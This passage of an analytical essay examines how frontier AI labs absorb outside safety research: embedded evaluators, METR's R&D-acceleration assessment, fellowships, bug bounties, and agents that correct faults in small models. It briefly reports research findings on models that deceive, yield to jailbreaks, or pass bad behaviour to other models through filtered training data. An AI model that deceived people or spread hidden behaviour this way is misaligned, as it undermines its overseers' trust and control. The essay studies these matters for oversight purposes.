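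*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for the work, but OpenAI has to approve the people it sends. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what employees were worried about. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, was harsher about the agreements than most critics, but the terms it objected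 to are public.

A dispute over firings made these limits look worse. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, OpenAI lost a gatekeeper in Korbak, who knew both the company's systems and the work of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach, because he had been their technical contact. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from employees, whatever their contracts allow.

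Anthropic's program has weaknesses too. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest of the program's three levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. These ties are in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which requires evaluators to be independent of the company. METR has a stronger claim to independence because it accepts no payment for its assessments, though labs do give it free use of their models.

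By the end of November, one team was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to narrower projects, at least one of which hadn't started. The announced terms cover what evaluators can see and publish and whom they can complain to, but they don't give evaluators the power to delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't have much influence on a company's decisions.

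### A finding Anthropic might not have wanted

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on November 5, gives some idea of how much influence an outside finding has. Under an arrangement that began before the September promises, Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI.

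Anthropic's policy contains thresholds for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a comment included in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

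Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day and accepted many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood under its policy, and announce new safety measures. He didn't say that the company had crossed a threshold or that it would slow down.

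Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If Anthropic decides that it hasn't crossed the threshold, it may be judging ambiguous data honestly, but it would still be judging itself against its own threshold, using evidence that hardly anyone else can see.

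### Unable or unwilling?

The labs understand outside testing and threshold policies, since they run similar tests themselves and write the policies. They have plenty of what Zahra and George call potential capacity. When they fall short, either they lack realized capacity, meaning they can't put what they know into practice, or they have decided that the rule is too burdensome.

Some evidence suggests that outside testing is difficult in practice. Anthropic said in 2023 that its work with METR took a lot of support from its engineers. In its report of May 2026, METR thanked staff at four companies for putting substantial effort into a process with "no established template". Anthropic's year of working with METR on risk reports may have made it easier to bring evaluators inside. A company without that experience would need longer to arrange secure equipment, contracts and people to answer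 questions.

But the history of testing suggests that labs were held back more by what they would have to give up, or at least by their priorities, than by a lack of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR access to unreleased models in early 2023 and then apparently stopped for a year, even though they had just shown they could do it. Anthropic's five-week sprint in the autumn of 2026 similarly suggests that it could have brought evaluators inside earlier if it had wanted to. The revised pause policy makes the trade-off explicit, because whether Anthropic would stop depends partly on how far ahead it is.

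The requests a lab refuses would be more informative than the ones it grants. A lab that lacks capacity can be expected to refuse requests that take a lot of work, such as building a new tool for looking inside a model, and agree to easy ones. A lab that is worried about what outsiders will find or reveal can be expected to refuse sensitive requests even when they are easy. Giving an evaluator a Slack account takes a few minutes, so OpenAI seems to have withheld one by choice rather than for lack of capacity. That choice may be defensible, since the messages could include customers' secrets and legal advice, and removing those would take real work.

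Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Outsiders will then be able, for the first time, to compare the access an embedded evaluator requested with the access it received. OpenAI and Transluce also plan to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. If practical problems caused the narrow terms, access should widen as OpenAI solves them. If the requests it still refuses are easy to meet but sensitive, lack of capacity will be a poor explanation for the refusals.

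The pause pledge needs a different test. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because its competitors would carry on, a reason that would no longer apply if a law made every developer stop at the same threshold. Its explanation would be much more believable if it supported such a law even when its own models were close to the threshold. If it opposed the law, the more likely explanation would be that it considers pausing too damaging whatever its rivals do.

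## What has reduced rejection in other firms?

A new law can lead a company to accept an outside idea it had rejected as too expensive, but it does little to sway an engineer who thinks outsiders have nothing to teach her, or to help a team in which nobody can understand the research. Companies in other industries have tried to solve these problems, and researchers have studied some of the attempts at chemical companies, Danish manufacturers, a telecommunications group and similar firms. None of this evidence comes from frontier AI labs.

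Hannen and colleagues distinguish between direct and indirect remedies for the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude. Direct remedies are meant to improve people's opinion of outside knowledge, while indirect remedies are meant only to stop that opinion from affecting decisions. For example, a firm could use a direct remedy by sending engineers to work at a university for six months, hoping they come back with more respect for academics. It could use an indirect one by removing the authors' names from proposals before the engineers judge them.

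Attitudes usually change slowly, so an indirect remedy should work sooner than one that tries to change them. But the company has to apply an indirect remedy to every decision, while an engineer who has lost her prejudice needs no more help.

Either kind can also reduce rejection too much, so that engineers start to accept bad ideas. Researchers have rarely checked for this, because they tend to measure people's attitudes or how much outside knowledge people say they used, not whether the knowledge was good.

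### What managers try

Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 people in research and development and held three six-hour meetings with senior managers from six large German companies. Every interviewee remembered a case in which the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude had hurt their company, often by delaying or ending a project. Together, the interviewees had used 13 remedies.

| Remedy | Interviewees who mentioned it (out of 32) | Type |
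| --- | --- | --- |
| More meetings and contact between partners | 32 | Direct |
| A climate that encourages new ideas | 27 | Direct |
| Clear goals and separate responsibilities | 25 | Direct |
| Persuasion, such as success stories | 24 | Direct |
| Rewards or pressure from managers | 18 | Direct |
| Outside experts who check the project | 14 | Indirect |
| Checklists and rankings of ideas | 13 | Direct |
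| People appointed to mediate and promote outside knowledge | 12 | Indirect |
| Crowdsourcing, competitions and prizes | 10 | Direct |
| Moving staff between projects | 9 | Direct |
| Teaching staff about the NIH attitude | 8 | Direct |
| Learning from colleagues' example | 7 | Direct |
| Controlling what staff hear about the source | 5 | Indirect |

Managers clearly prefer direct remedies, though which remedies count as direct is debatable. A checklist that makes engineers score every proposal on the same criteria seems to affect their decisions more than their attitudes. The least common remedy was to promote an idea while withholding details about its source that colleagues were likely to object to.

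Only three of the 13 (climate, persuasion and colleagues' example) affect whether someone notices an outside idea, which Hannen and colleagues consider a serious gap. More meetings, for example, won't help if nobody has opened the paper.

The counts show what is popular but not whether it works. Everyone used meetings, but many people considered them a fairly superficial fix. Advice for managers has the same weakness. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Beating 'Not Invented Here' Syndrome* recommends rewards for staff who doubt the value of outside ideas. Huawei, for example, ties engineers' appraisals to the results of their work with outsiders, and Procter & Gamble has an award called Proudly Found Elsewhere. For staff who resist more stubbornly, the article recommends requiring them to look first for an existing solution to adopt, then for one to adapt, before inventing their own.

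These are sensible responses to an engineer who gets no credit for using someone else's design. The article also says that companies should reward outside and inside ideas equally, which is safer than a special bonus that could lead people to adopt weak ideas. But it doesn't compare staff who got the rewards with staff who didn't. It calls moving people between jobs highly effective, while Hannen and colleagues doubt that the benefit lasts or carries over to other settings, but neither source tested this.

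### Open cultures and new recruits

Herzog and Leker (2010), in *Open and closed innovation*, compared the cultures of three business units at a multinational chemical company. According to Hannen and colleagues' summary, 109 employees rated their own attitudes on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant a stronger NIH attitude. The average was 2.42 where the culture favored open innovation and 3.7 where it didn't. The gap is large, since the standard deviation within each group was about 1 point.

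However, the 109 people came from only three units, so any other difference between the units could explain the gap. For example, a unit that depends on outside technology may also hire people who already like working with outsiders. All three units belonged to the same company, which rules out differences between employers, but nobody changed a unit's culture to test whether attitudes would change.

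Culture can also make the attitude worse. Hannen and colleagues describe a study by Burcharth and Fosfuri (2015) of 169 small and medium-sized Danish firms. It found a stronger NIH attitude in firms with more institutionalized ways of introducing new employees, such as putting all recruits through the same formal program. This is probably because these programs make recruits identify strongly with the firm, which may lead them to overrate what their own group knows. The link was weaker in firms with highly specialized knowledge.

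New employees need some introduction, so Hannen and colleagues recommend changing its content to preserve recruits' respect for outsiders. For instance, a firm could invite outside researchers to teach part of it. The Danish study can't show whether that would work, because it compared firms as they were. It also measured the attitude with just two questions about employees in general. The survey of 331 Danish manufacturers that linked training to a weaker effect of the NIH attitude has similar limits.

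### Taking the outsider's point of view

An engineer who receives an outside proposal could ask how its authors arrived at it, what they would consider its best feature, and why they thought it was worth sharing. Psychologists call this perspective taking. Hannen and colleagues picked it from a list of 23 techniques for reducing bias because people can learn it and earlier research had found that it reduces stereotyping. In one study they cite, diversity made teams more creative only when members were told to take each other's perspectives.

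In 2016 the researchers emailed 5,000 research and development professionals who had submitted solutions to other organizations' problems through an open innovation intermediary. The 12 percent who gave usable answers each chose a recent project with an outside partner, which produced data on 565 projects. They rated the partner's information, how much of it they had absorbed, how often they had tried to see things from the partner's side, and how well the project had gone.

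Each standard deviation toward a more negative attitude was associated with 0.338 points less absorption, which Hannen and colleagues calculate as a drop of about 6 percent. Lower absorption was associated with less successful projects. The attitude did less harm among people who took their partner's perspective, and they conclude that perspective taking brings staff with an NIH attitude up to a level comparable to colleagues without one.

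Their published coefficients support a weaker claim. The table shows the absorption these coefficients imply, relative to the average respondent. Each label means one standard deviation above or below average.

| Attitude to the partner's knowledge | Little perspective taking | Much perspective taking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More positive than average | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| More negative than average | −0.68 | +0.01 |

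Among people who often took the partner's perspective, those with a more negative attitude absorbed as much as the average respondent, but half a point less than those with a more positive attitude. Among people who did little perspective taking, the gap between the two attitudes was 0.86 points, so perspective taking went with a gap about two-fifths smaller. Perspective takers absorbed more whatever their attitude, so most of the improvement among people with a more negative attitude has little to do with bias.

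The people in the bottom row weren't very negative, either. They would score about 3.3 on a scale where 4 is neutral, so on balance they thought well of their partner's information. For someone at 5, the same equation predicts absorption 1.34 points below average with little perspective taking and 0.37 points below with a lot. That would be a big improvement, but she would still absorb less than an unbiased colleague. Such people were also uncommon, since only 56 projects had scores well above neutral. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports, apparently from the same survey, that only 16 percent of projects were entirely unaffected by the NIH attitude, but this presumably treats anyone who gave a partner less than perfect marks as affected.

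More importantly, the study was a survey and did not train anyone to take a partner's perspective. The same pattern could arise because a friendly partner who explains things clearly is easier both to understand and to learn from. The respondents chose which project to describe and supplied all the ratings themselves. They had also offered their own solutions to other organizations, so they knew what it was like to be the outsider.

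Absorption accounted for only about a quarter of the link between attitude and project success, so some of the low ratings may have been fair judgments of poor information.

Hannen and colleagues call for field experiments, and one would be fairly easy to run. A company could randomly choose half of its review teams to answer questions like the ones above before judging outside proposals. The proposals would need to include some that independent experts consider bad. If the teams that answered the questions accepted more of the good proposals but no more of the bad ones, the technique would have improved their judgment and not just made them more lenient.

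### Hiding who had the idea

If people reject an idea because of its source, they should judge it more fairly when they don't know the source. *Blinded by the person?* (Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) tested this at a large multinational technology company. Thirty-eight innovation managers each rated 48 ideas that employees had recently submitted, on subjects such as self-driving vehicles and logistics. The screen showed the proposer's name, unit and location for about half of the ratings, chosen at random, and nothing about the proposer for the rest. The managers didn't know they were taking part in an experiment.

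This was a direct test of part of the NIH attitude, which includes prejudice against other units and other places. Managers did not favor ideas from their own unit and country, although the researchers had predicted that they would and that hiding the source would remove the advantage. The average score was 3.35 out of 7 when managers could see the source and 3.29 when they couldn't. Hiding the source also made no clear difference to how ideas from a manager's own unit fared against the rest.

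That last estimate is imprecise because only about 13 percent of the ratings were for ideas from the manager's own unit. The data can't rule out that hiding the source removes an advantage of around 0.4 points. Dahlander and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 1,543 people, in which hiding the proposer again made little or no difference. But that experiment varied only whether the proposer's name was male or female, so it doesn't make the result for other units more certain.

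The NIH attitude might still matter when an idea comes from another company. All the proposers in the field experiment were fellow employees. The managers had volunteered to help colleagues develop ideas, and they weren't comparing the proposals with designs of their own. They were only scoring early ideas and had no budget to divide. Dahlander and colleagues suggest that bias may appear only when people have to choose between ideas. They cite Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), who found that middle managers favored ideas from their own division.

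Hiding names also leaves the text unchanged, so an idea in unfamiliar vocabulary will still look unfamiliar. And it removes useful information, such as whether the proposer's previous ideas worked. Dahlander and colleagues therefore think hiding names may be most useful as a small trial to find out whether a company has a bias before it tries to fix one.

### A second opinion from competitors

Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company, gave its managers more information. It had invested in around 400 start-ups, but very few of its business units worked with them. In *How to Make Open Innovation Work Better?* (2026), Chesbrough and Bez describe a three-step routine that got some of the units to reconsider.

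Telefónica tells other telecommunications companies about promising start-ups that its own units have passed over. It tracks which companies work with those start-ups and how the projects go, partly through a shared database, and reports this back to its business units. The companies tell each other whether a project succeeded but keep detailed figures to themselves, partly because of competition law.

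At first, Telefónica's innovation staff hoped to embarrass the units by showing that a rival such as Orange could work with a start-up the units had turned down. This seldom worked, except when the rival was a respected direct competitor and the manager was new to working with start-ups. Evidence that the product worked was more persuasive. One unit hesitated for 18 months over a Spanish AI start-up, then signed a contract after Vodafone did. A competitor's contract also suggested that the start-up would survive, and it gave the manager some protection from blame if the project failed.

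Chesbrough and Bez treat the units' reluctance as a case of the NIH attitude, which they redefine as a bias caused by missing information. But the units had ordinary business reasons for refusing. Some start-ups had no finished product or might not last six months, and one manager had already committed to similar technology. The head of Telefónica's Silicon Valley office reported that units preferred well-known companies such as Intel and Cisco, which are outsiders too. So the routine probably addressed uncertainty about whether an idea was worth the risk more than dislike of outsiders.

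The case is also weak evidence that the routine caused the change. Of the 27 interviews behind it, 13 were with Telefónica's global director of partnerships, who had led the effort to overcome the units' resistance. Chesbrough and Bez don't count how many start-ups the units adopted before and after, and they had no comparison group. Telefónica had meanwhile started to favor more mature start-ups and to involve unit managers in choosing them, and either change could have made the units more willing to adopt them. The best sign that the routine helped is that business units began asking for news of the start-ups.

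### Gatekeepers and shepherds

Somebody still has to act on good information about an outside idea. In *Making a marriage of materials* (2017), ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter divide that work into searching for outside knowledge, assimilating it (making sense of it for the company), and promoting its use. They used interviews and a large survey of R&D scientists and engineers to study which combinations of these activities help people innovate.

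Two combinations of activities reduced rejection. Gatekeepers search for knowledge and assimilate it, while shepherds assimilate knowledge and then promote its use. In Zahra and George's terms, gatekeepers add to a firm's potential capacity and shepherds to its realized capacity. A gatekeeper might find a university's method for detecting faults and explain what it would mean for the company's machines. A shepherd would adapt the method to those machines and then persuade the production manager to schedule it.

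Both roles include assimilation, which suggests that finding and promoting ideas are less useful without it. Imperial College London, where some of the research took place, says a company will most likely lose new knowledge if the people who scout for it just introduce it and move on.

The survey compared people in roles they already had, so some of their success may be due to talent or influence. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe gatekeepers as the best technical performers in an organization, usually low in the hierarchy and easy to identify, who "cannot be created by management". Twelve of Hannen and colleagues' interviewees had nevertheless tried to create a similar role by appointing people to promote outside knowledge. If the slides are right, a company would do better to find employees who already do this and give them more time for it.

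Authority matters too. *Internal organization and absorptive capacity in open innovation* models how a firm's gains from outside knowledge depend on how specialized its gatekeepers are and on who makes decisions. A gatekeeper who can approve a trial herself has less need for someone to guide the idea through the firm than one who must convince three departments.

### Hiring someone who already knows

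A company with nobody who understands a field can hire someone who does. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that this would work quickly, because a new employee doesn't know the firm's routines or who is responsible for what. Later researchers tested whether firms learn by hiring. They used patents, which show where inventors work and which earlier inventions they build on.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed engineers who moved from American semiconductor companies to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to build on the old employer's knowledge if it depended less on its own past inventions, if the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and if the engineer worked outside its core technologies.

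This can be reconciled with the theory that firms learn best from knowledge close to their own. A firm can read and understand nearby knowledge without hiring anyone, so a new employee adds most when her field is unfamiliar. She is probably also less likely to meet colleagues who are defending a rival design if she works outside the core technologies.

In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) compared how often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring her, using similar patents as a control. Citations rose by an estimated 219 percent, but almost half of the increase came from the inventor building on her own earlier work, and her share remained high for a surprisingly long time.

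Hiring therefore seems to bring an idea into a company faster than Cohen and Levinthal's doubts would suggest. They were still partly right, because much of the knowledge stays with the person who brought it, and the company may lose it if she leaves. The increase may overstate the effect of hiring, because a company that has just decided to enter a field will both hire people from it and start using its ideas.

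### Which remedy for which problem?

None of these remedies improves a bad idea or makes an unprofitable one profitable, although a competitor's experience can correct a mistaken belief that an idea won't be profitable. The strongest test was a randomized experiment on hiding an idea's source, and it found no effect. Most of the encouraging results come from comparisons between people or firms that already differed.

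| Remedy | Reason for non-use it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings, rewards and job rotation | Dislike of the source | Very weak: managers' accounts and company examples |
| A culture that favors open innovation | Dislike of the source | Weak: three units of one company |
| A less inward-looking introduction for recruits | Dislike of the source | Weak: a survey of 169 firms, none of which tested a new program |
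| Training | Lack of understanding; dislike of the source | Weak: one survey of 331 firms |
| Taking the outsider's perspective | Dislike of the source | Weak to moderate: a survey of 565 projects, with no trial of training |
| Hiding the source | Dislike of the source | Good test with no effect among colleagues; ideas from other companies not tested |
| News of competitors' experience | Doubt that the idea will pay; lack of attention | Weak: one company with no comparison group |
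| Gatekeepers | Lack of attention; lack of understanding | Moderate: interviews and a large survey |
| Shepherds | Nobody carries an understood idea into use | Moderate: the same interviews and survey |
| Hiring from the field | Lack of understanding | Moderate: patent studies, one with before-and-after comparisons |

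## Which of these conditions do frontier labs have?

Frontier labs already have many employees who know the field, while other firms had to find such people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers who read outside papers and can try the methods on their own company's models. Most of a lab's absorptive capacity for safety work consists of what these people know, so it can shrink quickly if they leave.

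### When a lab dissolves a safety team

OpenAI has dissolved two teams of this kind. The superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and the AGI-readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had also dropped safety from the most significant activities it lists in its tax filings. When the magazine's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing".

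If OpenAI's researchers thought the same, it would be a bad sign, because a company in lockout can no longer see the value of the field it has left. But a spokesperson may know little about the research. OpenAI also kept other safety staff, including Korbak and Balesni, who worked there until October 2026.

Dissolving a team lowers absorptive capacity only if its members leave or stop following the field. Moving them into other teams could help, since Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm in a fast-changing field should expose many of its people to outside work. But the move could also give them product deadlines that leave no time to read. Those who leave may take their knowledge to a competitor, as Jan Leike did when he went from leading the superalignment team to Anthropic.

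OpenAI is probably at less risk of lockout in the superalignment team's subject than in the AGI-readiness team's. Many of its engineers know enough machine learning to follow a new paper on controlling models, but far fewer are likely to know enough about government or emergency planning to judge work on how a country should prepare for advanced AI.

Dissolving a team can also leave outside researchers with no one at the lab to read their work. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on superalignment, and about five months later it dissolved its Superalignment team. Researchers who had planned projects around the team's questions probably lost the employees most able to use their results.

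One could look for lockout by comparing OpenAI with other labs over several years. Lockout would be a good explanation if OpenAI tested less outside work in these two fields after the teams closed, and still ignored the fields after outsiders got impressive results. If it returned to them as soon as the results improved, it had probably just chosen other priorities.

### Fellowships

A fellowship lets a lab work with an outsider for a few months without hiring them permanently. Anthropic started its fellowship with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, each matched with a mentor from its staff, and by 2026 it was running several cohorts a year. USC Viterbi (2026), which advertised the program to its engineering students, listed five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

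OpenAI (2026) announced its own Safety Fellowship on April 6, hours after The New Yorker's article appeared. The timing made the program look like a replacement for the lost teams, though OpenAI is very unlikely to have planned it in those few hours. The terms for the fellowship's stipend, computing, access and required output come from *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

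| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Six months in the pilot, later four | Almost five months, ending in February 2027 |
| Weekly stipend | $3,850 | $3,850 |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Access | Mainly public models and tools | No internal systems |
| Output | Over 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers | Each fellow must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset |

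At these rates, a four-month fellowship costs Anthropic about $125,000 in stipend and computing, not counting the mentor's time. Google DeepMind researchers also supervise outsiders through independent programs such as MATS, where Neel Nanda has mentored many participants.

Anthropic's figure of 80 percent counts papers, which are not evidence of uptake. But fellows also helped develop inoculation prompting, which Anthropic then used in training Claude. Other fellows worked on what Anthropic calls subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Bad behavior spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only if the two models shared a base model. A lab can act on this finding fairly easily by checking which model produced its training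 data.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), another product of the fellowship, describes an AI agent that corrects safety failures in language models with very little human help. The code is public, so other labs can try the agent without rebuilding it from the paper.

The fellowship probably works well because it supplies several missing conditions. The mentor can act as a gatekeeper, who explains what the lab needs, and as a shepherd, who takes the result to colleagues. The research is also targeted, because Anthropic requires projects to fit its research priorities. That requirement also makes a fellow unlikely to bring in an idea that the lab hasn't already thought worth pursuing. The economics and policy track widens the range of subjects, but somebody who thinks the priorities are wrong will have trouble finding a mentor.

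OpenAI's first fellows are still at work, so it is too early to tell whether the company will use their research. A fellowship can't replace an in-house team in any case. A fellow who spends five months without access to the company's systems won't learn how it trains and releases models, and an employee still has to understand her results well enough to use them.

### Why outside experts are hard to involve

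Much more research covers companies that build or use AI but aren't frontier labs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on making AI fair, private, understandable and safe. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Few dealt with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers still need to study.

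They found that few practitioners before 2022 had used the free software that Microsoft, IBM and Google offered for checking whether a model treats groups of people fairly, but that many have used such toolkits in their daily work since 2023. People still misread the results, though. In one study from 2023, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. This is what one would expect if code makes an outside method easier to test without making it easier to understand.

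More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies gave them too little support. Over 100 report that guidelines and tools were too general for the product at hand. The problems reported most often may not be the ones that did the most damage.

Companies that wanted outside help often couldn't arrange it. In two of the studies, the internal team was keen to have outside experts evaluate a model, but the attempts failed because the schedules didn't match and there wasn't enough money. Managers elsewhere didn't want to show unfinished features to outsiders. Companies usually brought in users only after settling a product's main features, when acting on a serious objection would have been expensive.

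Nearly all of these obstacles concern time, money and skill, with little sign of the not-invented-here (NIH) attitude. Interviews may miss that attitude, though, because people are more willing to admit that they had no budget than that they looked down on outsiders. Many of the interviewees were also the employees arguing for responsible AI, who had less reason to do so.

Deng and colleagues want companies to make outside engagement routine instead of relying on goodwill. Companies would budget for it, set up lawful ways to share data, and decide in advance how an outsider's finding reaches the people who can act on it. Their suggestions include standing panels of experts and review boards, though they note that the few existing review boards often lack clear authority. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know such companies from the inside, but their employer has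 an interest in the subject. They still acknowledge that an evaluation isn't truly independent if the company pays for it and sets the terms.

Frontier labs have begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company on testing. Unlike a stranger who notices something wrong with a chatbot, these evaluators have a contract and a contact person.

### Who has to answer a report of a flaw?

Software companies have long run bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reporting security holes. Dangerous advice from a model doesn't fit these programs well, because there may be no faulty line of code to fix. When OpenAI opened its bounty program in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request.

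A bounty like Anthropic's helps a lab take in outside research because someone is assigned to read the reports and the people who submit them expect an answer. But the lab decides in advance which flaws it will pay for. A researcher who discovers that a model gives worse medical advice to people who write poorly may not qualify for a reward, even if the finding is more important than another jailbreak.

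California's Senate Bill 53 gives more help to employees than to outsiders. It requires large frontier developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously and to send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation. Members of the public can report serious incidents to a state office, but the law doesn't entitle them to a reply if they write directly to the lab.

Ordinary customer support is a poor substitute. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now pass users' reports to the teams that audit their models, but that support channels are rarely designed to pick up fairness or safety problems. People who label training data for AI companies, usually through contractors, also notice problems, such as instructions that introduce bias, but often have no way to tell the company.

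A lab could fix much of this with little effort by naming a person who must answer each report within, say, 30 days and give a reason if the lab does nothing. A deadline would keep reports from failing because nobody read them, though it wouldn't force the lab to accept more of them. If the lab published how many reports it received, tested and acted on, outsiders could see at which stage most of them stop.

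### Does a shared mission make labs less open?

Frontier labs tend to have a strong sense of purpose. Anthropic asks even applicants for a four-month fellowship to be interested in its mission of reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI, according to USC Viterbi's notice. The Danish survey of how firms introduce recruits suggests that strong identification with a company can contribute to the not-invented-here attitude.

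The German and Danish surveys that measured the attitude didn't include any frontier labs, so whether this happens there is an open question.

A strong mission could have either effect, depending on which group the staff identify with. Someone who thinks of herself mainly as an Anthropic employee may not like to admit that OpenAI has found a better way to stop models from lying. If she thinks of herself mainly as a person trying to make AI safe, the same discovery is good news. The second attitude is probably more common among safety researchers, who often move between labs, than among sales staff.

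A strong mission probably makes it harder for a lab's staff to accept critics' ideas, because a campaigner who says nobody should build these systems is telling them that the work they believe in does harm.

Some prejudice probably comes from people's training rather than their employer. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71 percent of them in academia. The 32 with a technical background tended to place less value on research that collects data from people, such as interviews and behavioral experiments, and to collaborate less with other disciplines. They were also less familiar with such methods, so the survey can't separate prejudice from lack of knowledge. But if labs hire mostly technical researchers, they may share these preferences and be less receptive to a psychologist's study of how chatbots affect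 lonely users than to a new benchmark.

A lab could measure all this with a short experiment. The lab would ask staff how strongly they identify with the company and with the wider field, then have them rate proposals with randomly assigned author names. If the mission is a problem, the staff who identify most with the company should mark down proposals attributed to rivals and critics more than their colleagues do.

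### AI agents that do the reading

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that people do a firm's learning. At frontier labs, AI agents now do some of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an early attempt, in which agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten common faults in small AI models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The version on Anthropic's blog had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

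For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each would pick a method, write it up as a short paper, train the small model for about half an hour, and get back its scores on three to five benchmarks without ever seeing the test questions. The score for each benchmark was

$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

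A model that went from 40 percent to 70 percent would have closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A separate program rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data, and methods that made the model clearly worse at general tasks didn't count.

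Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The contest was unfair, and Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The numbers in Anthropic's summary make the difference look especially large. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. According to Anthropic's text, the agents'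 best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

The study is more informative about where the agents got their methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published technique from researchers at Google. On power seeking, 95 percent used a family of training methods whose best-known member came from Stanford. Agents working for Anthropic thus repeatedly adopted a rival's method, and no engineer had to overcome a reluctance to use it.

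The agents also seem to have needed the outside literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey in the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Removing the forum cut it from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Both results fit Cohen and Levinthal's theory, but each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain the differences.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and found that the human's idea made no difference. The agents in both sets had read the same literature, so they may still have benefited from human research. The result suggests that agents can get what they need from outsiders' papers and gain little from further advice.

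### Will labs still need outsiders?

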